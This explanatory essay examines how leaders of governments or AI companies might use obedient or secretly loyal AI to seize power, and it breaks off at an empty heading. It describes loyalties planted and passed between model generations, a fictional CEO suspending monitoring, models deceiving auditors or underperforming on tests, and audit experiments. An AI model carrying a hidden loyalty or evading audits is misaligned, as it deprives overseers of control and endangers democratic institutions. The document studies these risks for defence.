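# Power grabs by governments and AI developers in plans for the transition to superintelligence

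## Three threats: rogue AI, rival states and one's own leaders

A transition plan is a published proposal for getting from today's artificial intelligence (AI) to superintelligence without a catastrophe. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. AI companies, research groups and private individuals have written about how to manage the transition, and their outlooks differ considerably. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the technology, aims to map the risks and begin a "battle plan" for getting through them. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the subject, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with something like current methods, and want governments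 to intervene forcefully enough to prevent it.

Most discussion of the transition centers on the fear that AI systems will escape human control and the fear that a hostile state will reach superintelligence first. Research on power grabs starts from a third possibility, in which the AI works as its makers intended and a head of government or the leaders of a national AI project or AI company use it to seize power at home.

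The word "alignment" can obscure this third case. In the narrow sense, aligned AI reliably does what those who direct it intend, whoever they are and whatever they want. Many people instead take the word to mean AI that is good for humanity, and so suppose that solving alignment would be enough. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a pseudonymous post by nonplus (2026) on the forum LessWrong, uses the narrow sense. It assumes that researchers have solved alignment and asks how fewer than 25 people might still end up controlling the future.

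The threats are easiest to sort by who ends up holding power. In an AI takeover, AI systems hold it against the wishes of all humans. If a rival state wins the race, a foreign government holds it, and its AI may be perfectly obedient. In a power grab, a few people from the country that built the AI hold it, and again the AI need not have malfunctioned. *Who May Command?*, a paper from GARP, an association of risk professionals, describes the machine in such cases as one that "obeys too well".

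Solving alignment removes the threat of rogue AI but not the threats from rival states and one's own leaders. If anything it makes those worse, since a would-be dictator has more use for an AI that follows orders. The three threats also overlap somewhat. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition, that someone could stage a coup with AI that only seems loyal, and rule for a while until the AI systems take power for themselves. They also note that a coup inside the leading AI country could give its new rulers effective control over the rest of the world, making it a foreign threat to other countries as well.

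80,000 Hours, the career-advice organisation that published *Extreme power concentration*, has written a fictional scenario in which AI stays under human control and the US beats its rival, yet a few of the country's own leaders still take power. In 2029 a US company called Apex AI builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists can. This sets off an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI doing the research. Chinese competitors are only months behind, so the US government puts all American AI development under a classified nine-seat council of officials and executives, with three seats for Apex. By 2035 the US economy has tripled while other nations have stagnated, and the AI has done what Apex wants throughout. There is still a president, but the council steers global markets, and over time the real decisions pass to the company executives, whose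 systems draft the proposals and filter the information that everyone else sees.

Extreme power concentration is an outcome, and a power grab is one way to reach it. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe an outcome in which AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses it to disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A power grab is the seizure of power by a person or small group through illegitimate means, in a way that escapes the checks on them. A power grab requires somebody who wants the power and acts to get it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence "without any coordinated power-seeking", in which machines displace humans from work, government and culture until institutions no longer have a reason to serve people.

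### Three ways to seize power

Scholars classify coups differently. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson divides them into military coups and executive coups, which include anything a sitting leader does to escape the limits of the office. Splitting executive coups into fast and slow ones gives the three classic forms.

In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government. A general sends battalions to the important buildings, threatens anyone likely to object and announces victory over the radio. This is illegitimate because commanding soldiers gives no one the right to choose who governs. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, explains in Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) that coups were not considered illegitimate through the 1970s. The norm against them developed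 from the 1980s to the early 2000s, as donors began to cut off aid after coups and regional organisations began to suspend members. Singh finds that the vulnerable countries are those that are neither consolidated democracies nor consolidated autocracies, especially if they are poor or have had coups before.

In a self-coup, a leader who holds power lawfully escapes the limits on that power in a single act, for instance by dissolving the legislature or imposing martial law. The leader has a right to the office only within those limits.

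Backsliding leads to the same result through small steps. The leader packs the courts and legislature with loyalists and rewrites laws to move power into the executive. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. Backsliding is hard to define because no single step has to be illegal. It is wrong because, over the course of these steps, the leader uses the powers granted to them to disable the people who could revoke those powers. Davidson concedes that the point at which backsliding becomes a coup is fuzzy.

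Legality can also be unclear in the sudden cases. Singh observes that since the norm against coups took hold, the officers who stage them have denied doing so. They say that the president's own actions were the real coup and that they will soon restore democracy. Sometimes they may be sincere. Singh interviewed plotters for around six hours each and talked to people who knew them, but still could not determine their motives. Some who convincingly blamed an elected leader's abuses turned out to have started plotting years before. Legality is even harder to judge when a coup coincides with a popular revolution, as in Egypt, Tunisia and the Philippines, where the army refused to fire on mass protests and pushed the ruler out instead.

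Singh's remedy is a norm that protects democratic civilian incumbents unless they overstay their terms or become dictators. That seems right, but someone still has to judge when a leader has done so, and in a constitutional crisis the president, the courts and the legislature may disagree. Any rule that AI systems must obey the law faces the same problem.

### Why a coup has always needed other people

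No one can seize power alone, whatever form the seizure takes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar observe that even dictators depend on soldiers to apply force, civil servants to carry out decisions and a workforce to keep the economy going. Stead and Hobbs add the ruling coalition, meaning the military commanders, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who are close enough to the top to challenge the leader themselves. Backsliding depends on such people too, and Davidson argues that a leader who dismantles checks has to keep supporters on side with a plausible ideology or justification, and so cannot be too brazen.

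All of these people can refuse, yet they often go along. The best-known explanation of why people go along with military coups comes from Singh's *Seizing Power*, which draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. As Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person has reason to do whatever the others are doing, rather than as a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. Officers fear both a civil war and being on the losing side, and both fears push them towards whichever side they expect to win.

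In a simplified version of the game, a colonel thinks that the coup will succeed with probability *p*, and that ending up on the losing side is equally bad whichever side that is. Backing the coup goes wrong with probability 1 − *p* and backing the government with probability *p*, so the colonel does better to back the coup whenever *p* is above one half. The colonel's opinion of the president doesn't affect this choice, because one colonel barely changes the outcome. If governments punish failed plotters three times as harshly as new regimes punish loyalists, the threshold rises to three quarters. Every other colonel is making the same calculation, so *p* is largely a guess about other people's guesses. Real officers are less self-interested than this, but Singh reports that some say they backed the side they thought was starting to win, though they preferred the other, because they did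 not want to drag the country into bloodshed.

The plotter's main job is to make officers believe that their colleagues support the coup, which is why plotters have long seized radio stations. In a 2019 *Foreign Policy* interview, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh explains that a broadcast works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He was discussing the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó, who had just called for an uprising. An officer who saw Guaidó's message on Twitter could not tell how many colleagues had seen it, and following the account would look like treason. Guaidó's video also showed only low-ranking soldiers, which proved little about the rest of the army. In another method, which Davidson takes from Singh's book, the plotter gathers the top commanders in one room and announces that all of them have agreed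 to the coup. If nobody objects, each commander leaves with good reason to think that the others support it.

A small minority can carry out a successful coup if enough other people stand aside. In Davidson's illustration, a tenth of the army storms the key buildings and silences the main commanders. Two thirds of the army would rather keep the old government, but they do nothing because they do not know that they are a majority. Soldiers' expectations of one another also protect settled democracies, where, according to Forethought, soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

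In a recent case in South Korea, too few people went along. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on late-night television. Heavily armed soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly in Seoul, according to the Associated Press report *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026). Lawmakers broke through, voted to repeal the measure and forced Yoon's cabinet to lift it within hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, found that the decree had no legal grounds. It also attributed the speed of the vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders passively.

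That fits Singh's account fairly well. Yoon made the broadcast, but it gave no convincing sign that the army and the political class supported the move, and the lawmakers' vote publicly signalled the opposite. Yoon had not even won over the cabinet. Several participants in the meeting before the announcement, including the prime minister, testified that Yoon informed them of the decision and did not invite them to deliberate. Still, the refusal to obey was only partial. The soldiers did turn up with weapons, and weeks after the impeachment Yoon used the presidential security forces to resist arrest. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for that resistance, for bypassing the cabinet and for falsifying the official proclamation. Yoon has appealed a separate life sentence for rebellion.

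Seizing power is also not enough, because a new ruler then has to run the country. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that took power successfully but met dissatisfaction in so many parts of society that it handed the country back to a more democratic regime. Ghana could not function well without the people who had stopped cooperating, and Davidson worries that a ruler with sufficiently capable AI could replace such people.

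## AI that obeys one person, openly or in secret

Forethought identifies three developments that would let a leader rule without the people every ruler has so far depended on. An AI workforce could have a singular loyalty, openly obeying one leader ahead of the law and the institution it works for. AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve everyone while covertly obeying a particular person or group. A few people could also have exclusive access to the strongest AI, which would make either kind of loyalty easier to arrange.

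The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and public administration, and that controls robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. The AI would need robots to do the physical work of soldiers and strikers. Forethought cites a rough estimate from early 2025 that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring the cost below $1. Even cheap robots would need much better software and hardware to match people at every task.

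### Replacing the people who could refuse

Singular loyalty can arise without anyone plotting it. AI companies and armies automate because their competitors do. Governments automate to improve services or save money, or because a leader finds AI easier to direct than civil servants. Forethought does not expect the resulting AI to be slavishly loyal by default, and thinks there will be pressure to make it follow the law, especially in government and the military. It worries that this pressure will fail, and illustrates this with a company, an army and a government.

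AI replaces the company's senior engineers and follows any legal instruction. Some of the engineers want it to have ethical limits as well, but management prevails by arguing that these would hurt productivity. The AI will therefore carry out orders that are wrong but legal, which may well include an order to build a hidden loyalty into the next model.

During a standoff with a rival power, officials buy robots to replace soldiers in the army. The head of state insists that the robots must obey him as commander-in-chief. Their makers hurriedly train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will obey an illegal order in some situations.

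In the government scenario, a popular president announces that AI throughout the executive branch will put presidential directives first and carry out only minimal legal checks. The press objects and officials resign, but the president goes ahead, and the courts give way under pressure. Resignations normally hamper a leader because the work stops, but here AI can do the work of the officials who leave.

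The commander-in-chief's claim is partly right, because a head of state usually does command the armed forces, and an army that picks which orders to obey is dangerous too. Today's military AI follows instructions, and a human operator is responsible for their legality. Without the operator, the AI must either obey every order or judge for itself whether an order is legal. Forethought prefers that the AI judge, even when a commander insists that the order is lawful, but concedes that people may not trust a machine to do so. A leader could also use AI to write legal justifications that would persuade the military AI to obey.

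Training AI to refuse unlawful orders would be a real obstacle to a leader who wanted robots to fire on legislators, but other cases are less clear. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to rule against President Yoon's martial law decree. Robots ordered to blockade the National Assembly on the night of the decree would have had only the president's word, the text of the constitution and their own judgment to go on. The human soldiers' passivity helped the lawmakers, and robots will not be passive in that way unless somebody designs them to be. Lawful AI is also little help against democratic backsliding, because no single step has to be illegal. The safeguard also depends on whoever trains the AI putting the law above the leader, which the leaders in Forethought's examples argue against.

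Before one person could seize power with obedient AI, many humans would have to agree to be replaced by it. A general who gives up soldiers loses a source of power, and legislators control the money. This is probably the best reason to expect replacement to be slow in a mature democracy. Forethought argues, however, that millions of AI researchers could speed up weapons development so much that an army that held back would fall behind. In a crisis, a warning about coups would sound speculative compared with a visible enemy. People are also less likely to refuse a drone purchase than an order to storm a parliament, because the purchase doesn't look like a decision about a coup. Staff in an AI company have even less power to block their replacement, because a chief executive can replace them without asking a legislature.

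A coup would not require automating the whole army, since a small force can carry one out if the rest stand aside. If everyone knows that several brigades of robots will obey one person and cannot be talked out of it, that person starts with some guaranteed support. Partial automation might therefore sway the remaining human officers. This extrapolates from Singh's evidence, which comes entirely from coups by human troops.

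Holding power takes more than seizing it, as Ghana's military rulers discovered. Strikes and civil disobedience work because the economy and the state need people's labor. Forethought argues that once AI and robots provide that labor, refusing to work would no longer threaten the ruler. The ruler's allies would also lose their leverage, because AI could replace the generals and ministers who had supported the coup. Replacing all these people would require machines that can farm, repair, guard and administer, which is much harder than building enough armed robots to take a capital. A new ruler could therefore have overwhelming force but still need human workers for a long time, and resistance during that time might succeed.

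### How one generation of AI shapes the next

A society that prevented AI from being openly loyal to its leaders could still face AI that is secretly loyal. Kwon and colleagues (2026) propose a definition in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. A model has a secret loyalty when somebody has deliberately caused it to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, and has not disclosed this. Secret loyalties vary in how many situations bring them out and in how much the model decides for itself. They range from a fixed action triggered by a fixed signal to a model continually judging how best to help its principal.

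A simple loyalty might be enough for a weapon that has to obey a stranger's order on a single day. AI systems that do research, pass their loyalty on to their successors and hide it from inspectors would need a much more complex one.

Forethought thinks that the likeliest culprit is an executive at a leading AI project, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign spy could also do it. In 2025 it judged that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent AI system would be very difficult, because the job required a lot of technical work and somebody would notice. The company's engineers were a check on its chief in the same way that soldiers are a check on a president. Automating AI research removes that check, and the loyalty can then spread in five steps:

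1. The company replaces its researchers with AI that openly follows the leadership's instructions.
2. The leader orders this workforce to make the next model secretly loyal. No other human knows.
3. The new model does most of the work of designing the model after it, and passes the loyalty on.
4. The company's AI goes into government offices, security systems and the design of weapons. Military inspectors examine the finished product, but the loyalty entered several generations earlier, and the AI puts great effort into passing their tests.
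5. The leader gives an order, and the weapons follow it.

Most of the danger lies in the move from open to secret loyalty. People at the company only have to approve an AI workforce that does what management wants, which sounds like ordinary employment. That workforce can then build a secret loyalty into the company's products without their approval. Everyone can see the workforce's own loyalty, which is confined to the company, but the secret loyalty spreads wherever the products are used. A ministry might run hundreds of differently customised AI systems and believe the variety protects it, even though they are all built on the same compromised model.

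A secret loyalty would be hidden from most of the company developing the AI. Dave Banerjee's post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) includes this in its definition, describing a loyalty concealed from other legitimate actors, including the developer. Banerjee thinks that defenders have structural advantages. They could use these, for example, to protect the model, its training data and the computers that train it from secret changes, since planting a loyalty requires changing something the company can guard. However, a chief executive may have the authority to remove these protections.

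### A project leader and a company chief

A fictional scenario in Forethought's report combines open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development into one body, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Dr. Nathan Reeves, broad authority. Once the project's AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology. An AI adviser that only he can consult suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he orders it. Outside organisations test the systems rigorously but fail to detect this loyalty because the project is far ahead of them. The military puts the AI into its drones, tanks and communications. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares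 himself head of state.

Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, borrows its timeline and its fictional company, OpenBrain, from *AI 2027*, the group's widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. By July 2027 in Kastner's story, OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of superhuman AI programmers. Its CEO founded the company to cure cancer and fix the climate, and he also likes being in control. He expects the government to panic once it understands the next model, and perhaps to nationalise the company.

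The chief has private use of an unmonitored AI that refuses nothing. He uses it to explore whether he could make the company's models loyal to him. He lacks the skill to do this and doesn't dare ask his engineers, but the AI can do it. The main obstacle is the company's monitoring, which consists mostly of other AI systems set up to catch spies. In August the chief uses his authority, and a pretext that persuades a few submissive employees, to suspend that monitoring for a time. His AI then makes the models loyal to him. He tells himself that he can decide later whether to use their loyalty.

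The government then steps in, but too late. The president creates an oversight committee of officials and company representatives, and the chief loses his special privileges. Some committee members think about seizing more power, but the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. In early 2028 the government merges the rival American projects into OpenBrain's to stay ahead of China. The rivals' chiefs are suspicious and use their own AI to audit the model, but the model is capable enough to deceive the auditors. The committee dismisses their complaints as envy. By the end of 2028 the AI is running most social media and subtly improving the chief's reputation. It has also designed the military's autonomous weapons, with weaknesses that the Pentagon does not detect. The chief never needs to exploit these weaknesses. He becomes an adviser to a friendly president, replaces the other advisers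 with loyalists, and ends up holding the real power while the president rules in name only.

The two stories have different requirements:

| | Reeves | Kastner's chief |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Appointed head of the only frontier project | Head of a company 3 to 6 months ahead of its American rivals |
| People who might notice | AI has replaced the researchers | AI does most of the research, and a few staff give access without knowing why |
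| Loyalty of the AI | The AI really is loyal to him | The same, as a stated assumption |
| Audits | Outside testers lag too far behind to find anything | Rivals' AI is too weak to find anything |
| Use by the military | One supplier's AI runs drones, tanks and communications | The AI designs the weapons, though the takeover does not need them |
| Final step | Robots surround the White House | None, since influence is enough |

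Reeves's story depends heavily on the military. Forethought itself expects armies to be cautious about automation, and the Pentagon would have to entrust several kinds of weapon to a single supplier. Kastner's story doesn't depend on the military, but it requires an AI that is extraordinarily good at persuasion and a company that neglected security because security slowed down research. Both stories require a leader who wants the power, and Kastner leaves readers to judge how dubious that is. The AI Futures Project also thinks that a government with appropriate concern could stop insiders from seizing power this way, and more easily than it could prevent misalignment.

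Kastner also points out a tension between the scenario's assumption that developers can give AI the goals they intend and its assumption that nobody can confidently check what goals an AI has. If nobody can check, it is hard to see how the developers could know they had succeeded. Kastner thinks that many people in frontier AI companies hold both views anyway, and that safety researchers tend to doubt the first.

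The leader of a secret takeover has the most reason to care whom the AI serves, and he may not trust it. From outside, a takeover by a leader with obedient AI would look the same as one by an AI that is using the leader and will later discard him. The leader sees little more than an outsider does, because he acts on an AI's advice in both cases and a treacherous AI would have given the same advice. Any test good enough to reassure him would also let an honest auditor expose what he had done.

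Kastner hopes this will deter people, and it should deter some. Suppose a leader rates secure rule at 10, losing everything to a disloyal AI at 0, and their present position at 9. If *q* is the probability that the AI is loyal, the gamble is worth 10*q*, so the leader should take it only if *q* is above 0.9. But if the government is about to take the company away, and the leader rates that future at 5, the threshold falls to 0.5. Reeves and Kastner's chief both act when they fear someone else is about to take control of their work. The chief also takes the gamble earlier than he realizes. He thinks he can plant the loyalty now and decide later, but a disloyal AI has its chance as soon as he suspends the oversight.

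A conspirator who distrusts the AI could recruit people instead. Kastner considers a chief with a few senior allies, or a team of devoted lieutenants, and is unsure whether this makes success more likely. A group can do more than one person and needs less from the AI, but any member might reveal the plot. The AI's loyalty to the chief might not have to be very secret. A developer's model specification is the document that sets out how its AI should behave and whose instructions it should follow. If it leaves unclear whether the AI ultimately answers to the chief, staff who notice may already be loyal to him or may feel powerless to object.

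### What audits can find

Both leaders get away with it because the audits fail. An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden objectives. Researchers test these audits by planting an objective in a model and seeing whether other people, or other AI, can find it. Experiments so far suggest that questioning a model from outside is not enough, and that access to information about how it was made helps a good deal.

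In an early exercise, published in March 2025 by Marks and colleagues, one group trained a model with a hidden objective and other groups, with different levels of access, tried to find it. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), tools for examining the model's internal workings could recover the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

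Lamerton and Roger then built the first models with a narrow loyalty to a specific person, in this case a politician, using small, openly available models in three sizes. When a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to bring it out, and very rarely in similar conversations not meant to.

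Auditors questioned the models from outside in five ways and found nothing, even when they knew the circumstances that brought out the loyalty. Auditors who knew the politician but not the circumstances did slightly better, with a best result of about one success in six attempts. An automated auditor could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones either. The samples were small, at 20 or 30 attempts per test, but the results count against Forethought's judgment in 2025 that deception of this kind was basic and easy to discover.

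Inspecting the training data worked better. Another AI model read 100 randomly chosen training examples and rated how suspicious each one was. In one set, five of the seven examples with the highest rating were planted. In the set where planted examples were rarest, one of the three with the highest rating was planted. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single suspicious example would be enough to start an investigation, but warn that a more sophisticated attacker might produce data that looks innocent. More basically, auditors looking for a power grab can read only the data the company gives them, and the person running the company may be the suspect.

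In *AuditBench*, a broader test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another AI produce many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. With the best tool, it reached 87% on the easiest group, but the tool's advantage largely disappeared on the hardest.

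Some features of the test made the investigator's task easier. It could make ten guesses, and it knew that every model was hiding something, which a real auditor would not know. It also ran on a more capable model than the ones it examined. In both fictional scenarios the auditors are weaker than their target. The experiments did not test that case, but they show that even a stronger auditor often fails. Better auditing AI might do much better. *AuditBench* also found that tools that uncovered useful evidence often failed to help the investigator, because it neglected them or misread the results. Stronger investigators could plausibly overcome that problem.

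Kwon and colleagues think a secret loyalty gives defenders a starting point that ordinary misalignment doesn't, because it has a beneficiary. A power grab has few plausible beneficiaries, starting with the company's chief executive and the head of state. But Lamerton and Roger's auditors did poorly even when they knew the beneficiary, and testing every combination of person and circumstance quickly becomes impractical. Narrowing down the beneficiaries helps, but it can't replace access to the data and the model's internals.

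The researchers created all of these loyalties themselves. The closest case in a commercial product is a frontier model that, Kwon and colleagues report, systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. By their definition, this is a secret loyalty only if someone caused it deliberately and hid it.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US government accused Anthropic of being capable of something close to planting a loyalty in its AI. Anthropic was supplying AI to the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, and the two were arguing about whose limits military AI should respect. Much of the correspondence became public through the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the uncontested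 facts.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, though they permitted other sensitive work such as offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" wording.

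Amodei wrote to the Department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake would do. Anthropic also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a practice could be lawful and still do great harm. Amodei accepted that the Department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

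The Department argued that a supplier should not decide how the military uses its products. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Department would either label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created to stop sabotage, or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, writing that the commander-in-chief decides how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations and told defence contractors to stop doing business with it.

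There is a serious argument here, similar to the one behind worries about power grabs by companies. Unlike the president, the executives of an AI company are not elected. If a company could decide which lawful operations its AI would support, its leaders would have power over the armed forces without any of the checks on public office. Emil Michael, the Department's under secretary for research, said that at a meeting in December Anthropic had expected officials to call the company for approval whenever they needed an exception to one of its two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policies.

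Officials consistently asked for lawful uses, and nothing in the record shows them asking for AI that would break the law or serve the president personally. But the demand leaves the government to judge what is lawful, with no say for the supplier. Under the same arrangement, Forethought's robots obey a commander who insists that an order is legal. An ordinary official might want such a clause for convenience, and a leader planning a self-coup would want it too, so the clause is weak evidence of motive.

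The dispute was also about a contract, so it didn't test how a government would respond to a model that refused orders. Anthropic's limits were promises made by the Department as a customer, and the company could neither see what the Department asked Claude to do nor stop it by technical means. The closest case on record is from 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to enable the uses it needed, and nothing suggests that the agency complained.

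Michael's memo of 2 March, which gave the formal justification for the risk label, warned that the Department would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter future versions to reflect its own moral and policy judgments. This is in effect a fear that Claude would be secretly loyal to its developer, and the evidence for it was thin. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were very close to a deal. Lin also noted that nobody had explained why the Department's own testing would miss hidden biases. *AuditBench* and Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that such testing could miss them, so the general fear is reasonable, but it applies equally to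 every other supplier.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The ruling protects a company's right to argue with the government, but the Department can still buy AI from whomever it likes. MeriTalk reports that by June the Department had already completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic. In April an appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend a separate "supply chain risk" designation (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, 2026), which was made under a different statute (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Days after Lin's ruling, Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*).

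The case is therefore weak evidence about what officials want and stronger evidence about how much one supplier can achieve by refusing. Anthropic's two limits held until the Department insisted on removing them, and within hours of the break its rival OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that Lin's order describes. An AI company that refuses to build obedience to one leader into its models could meet the same response, as long as a capable rival is willing to sell.

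The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, points out that the executive branch has every reason to check government AI for objectives that favour the developer or a foreign power, but no such reason to check for hidden objectives that favour its own leaders. Bodies such as the National Security Agency can test for models that favour their developer or a foreign power.

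## Exclusive access to the strongest AI

Exclusive access, the third risk factor in Forethought's report, means that a few people can use the strongest AI while everyone else has weaker systems or none. This gap would help with most parts of a power grab, including hiding secret loyalties, because an auditor whose AI is weaker than the suspect's will struggle to find them. Exclusive access matters even if the army and the civil service never adopt AI. If everyone had AI that could plan political campaigns, break into computers and design weapons, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because its opponents could use the same tools.

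### From several companies to a few people

Training the largest models is becoming so expensive that few organisations can afford it. Forethought cites a 2024 estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Once a company has paid for a model, serving another customer costs little, which favours a monopoly. Governments may also merge projects to keep the technology from rival states or to pool chips. The first project to automate AI research could gain a growing lead over the others. A leading project could then protect its position by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them. Costs alone have not reduced the number of leading developers so far. By April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped one difficult science benchmark, and the same three make the strongest public models at the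 end of 2026.

Access can narrow inside a company too. Many employees of AI companies can use "helpful-only" models, which comply with requests that the public versions refuse. As models get better at hacking or weapons design, a responsible company will let fewer people use them that way. Forethought worries that such rules will not bind the chief executive, who can demand unmonitored use by citing productivity or the need to limit legal liability, or the head of state, who can cite national security. Automation also removes the researchers who need the models for their work. Restrictions meant to prevent misuse could therefore concentrate access to the strongest AI among the leaders whose demands are hardest to refuse.

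*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses "internal deployment" to mean the use of an AI system solely by the organisation that developed it. Access might be open to the whole company or limited to selected teams, a few leaders or, at the extreme, only the chief executive. Companies already use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee has said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues expect companies to have growing reasons to hold models back. AI that can do the work of a company's own researchers may be worth more to the company in-house than on sale, and selling it would also help competitors.

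Outsiders can't find out what an internal model can do by using it, as they can with a public one. Stix and colleagues add that an intelligence explosion could come almost entirely from better software, without the new data centres or chip purchases that outsiders usually watch for. According to Forethought, companies had no obligation in 2025 to disclose what their internal models could do, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests to hide its abilities.

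### How a three-month lead grows

Stix and colleagues give a simple calculation of how much AI could speed up AI research. They start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a developer can match the previous year's performance with a third of the computing power. They then suppose that automated researchers raise this to nine times a year. The company would then make a year's worth of the old progress in six months, because the square root of nine is three. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but measured by the time needed for the same progress, the company is moving twice as fast.

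The same arithmetic extends to two companies. The numbers are illustrative, except for the threefold yearly improvement and the initial doubling of speed. Company A is three months ahead of company B. When A automates its research, its speed doubles, then doubles again every three months because better AI does better research. B goes through the same stages three months later. An "ordinary month" is the progress a company would make in a month without automation.

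| Months since A automated research | A's speed over the last three months | A's total progress (ordinary months) | B's total progress (ordinary months) | Gap (ordinary months) | A's advantage in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 0 | −3 | 3 | 1.3× |
| 3 | 2× | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1.7× |
| 6 | 4× | 18 | 6 | 12 | 3× |
| 9 | 8× | 42 | 18 | 24 | 9× |
| 12 | 16× | 90 | 42 | 48 | 81× |

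After a year, B is still only three months behind by the calendar, but the gap has grown from three ordinary months of algorithmic progress to 48. This gives A an 81-fold advantage in algorithms alone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the combined effect of more computing power, better algorithms and better use of finished models at more than 30-fold a year. At that rate, A's advantage is worth roughly 15 months of recent overall progress, which is a big difference between two AI models but much less than a four-year lead.

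The gap in ordinary months is the calendar lag multiplied by the leader's average speed over that lag, so it grows only while research keeps accelerating. If A's speed had doubled once and stayed there, the gap would have stopped growing at six ordinary months. If A runs into a limit at month 12, perhaps because there are no more big improvements to find, B reaches the same limit at month 15 and the gap disappears. The gap also shrinks if B gets A's technology. If B could buy each version of A's research AI one month after A began to use it, the gap at month 12 would be 18 ordinary months.

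By month 15, B can do anything A could do at month 12. To seize power through its lead, A would have to do something irreversible within three months or stop B from catching up. Forethought's point about buying up chips and sabotaging rivals is therefore very important, as is how quickly a leader can turn better AI into power.

### What a lead could buy

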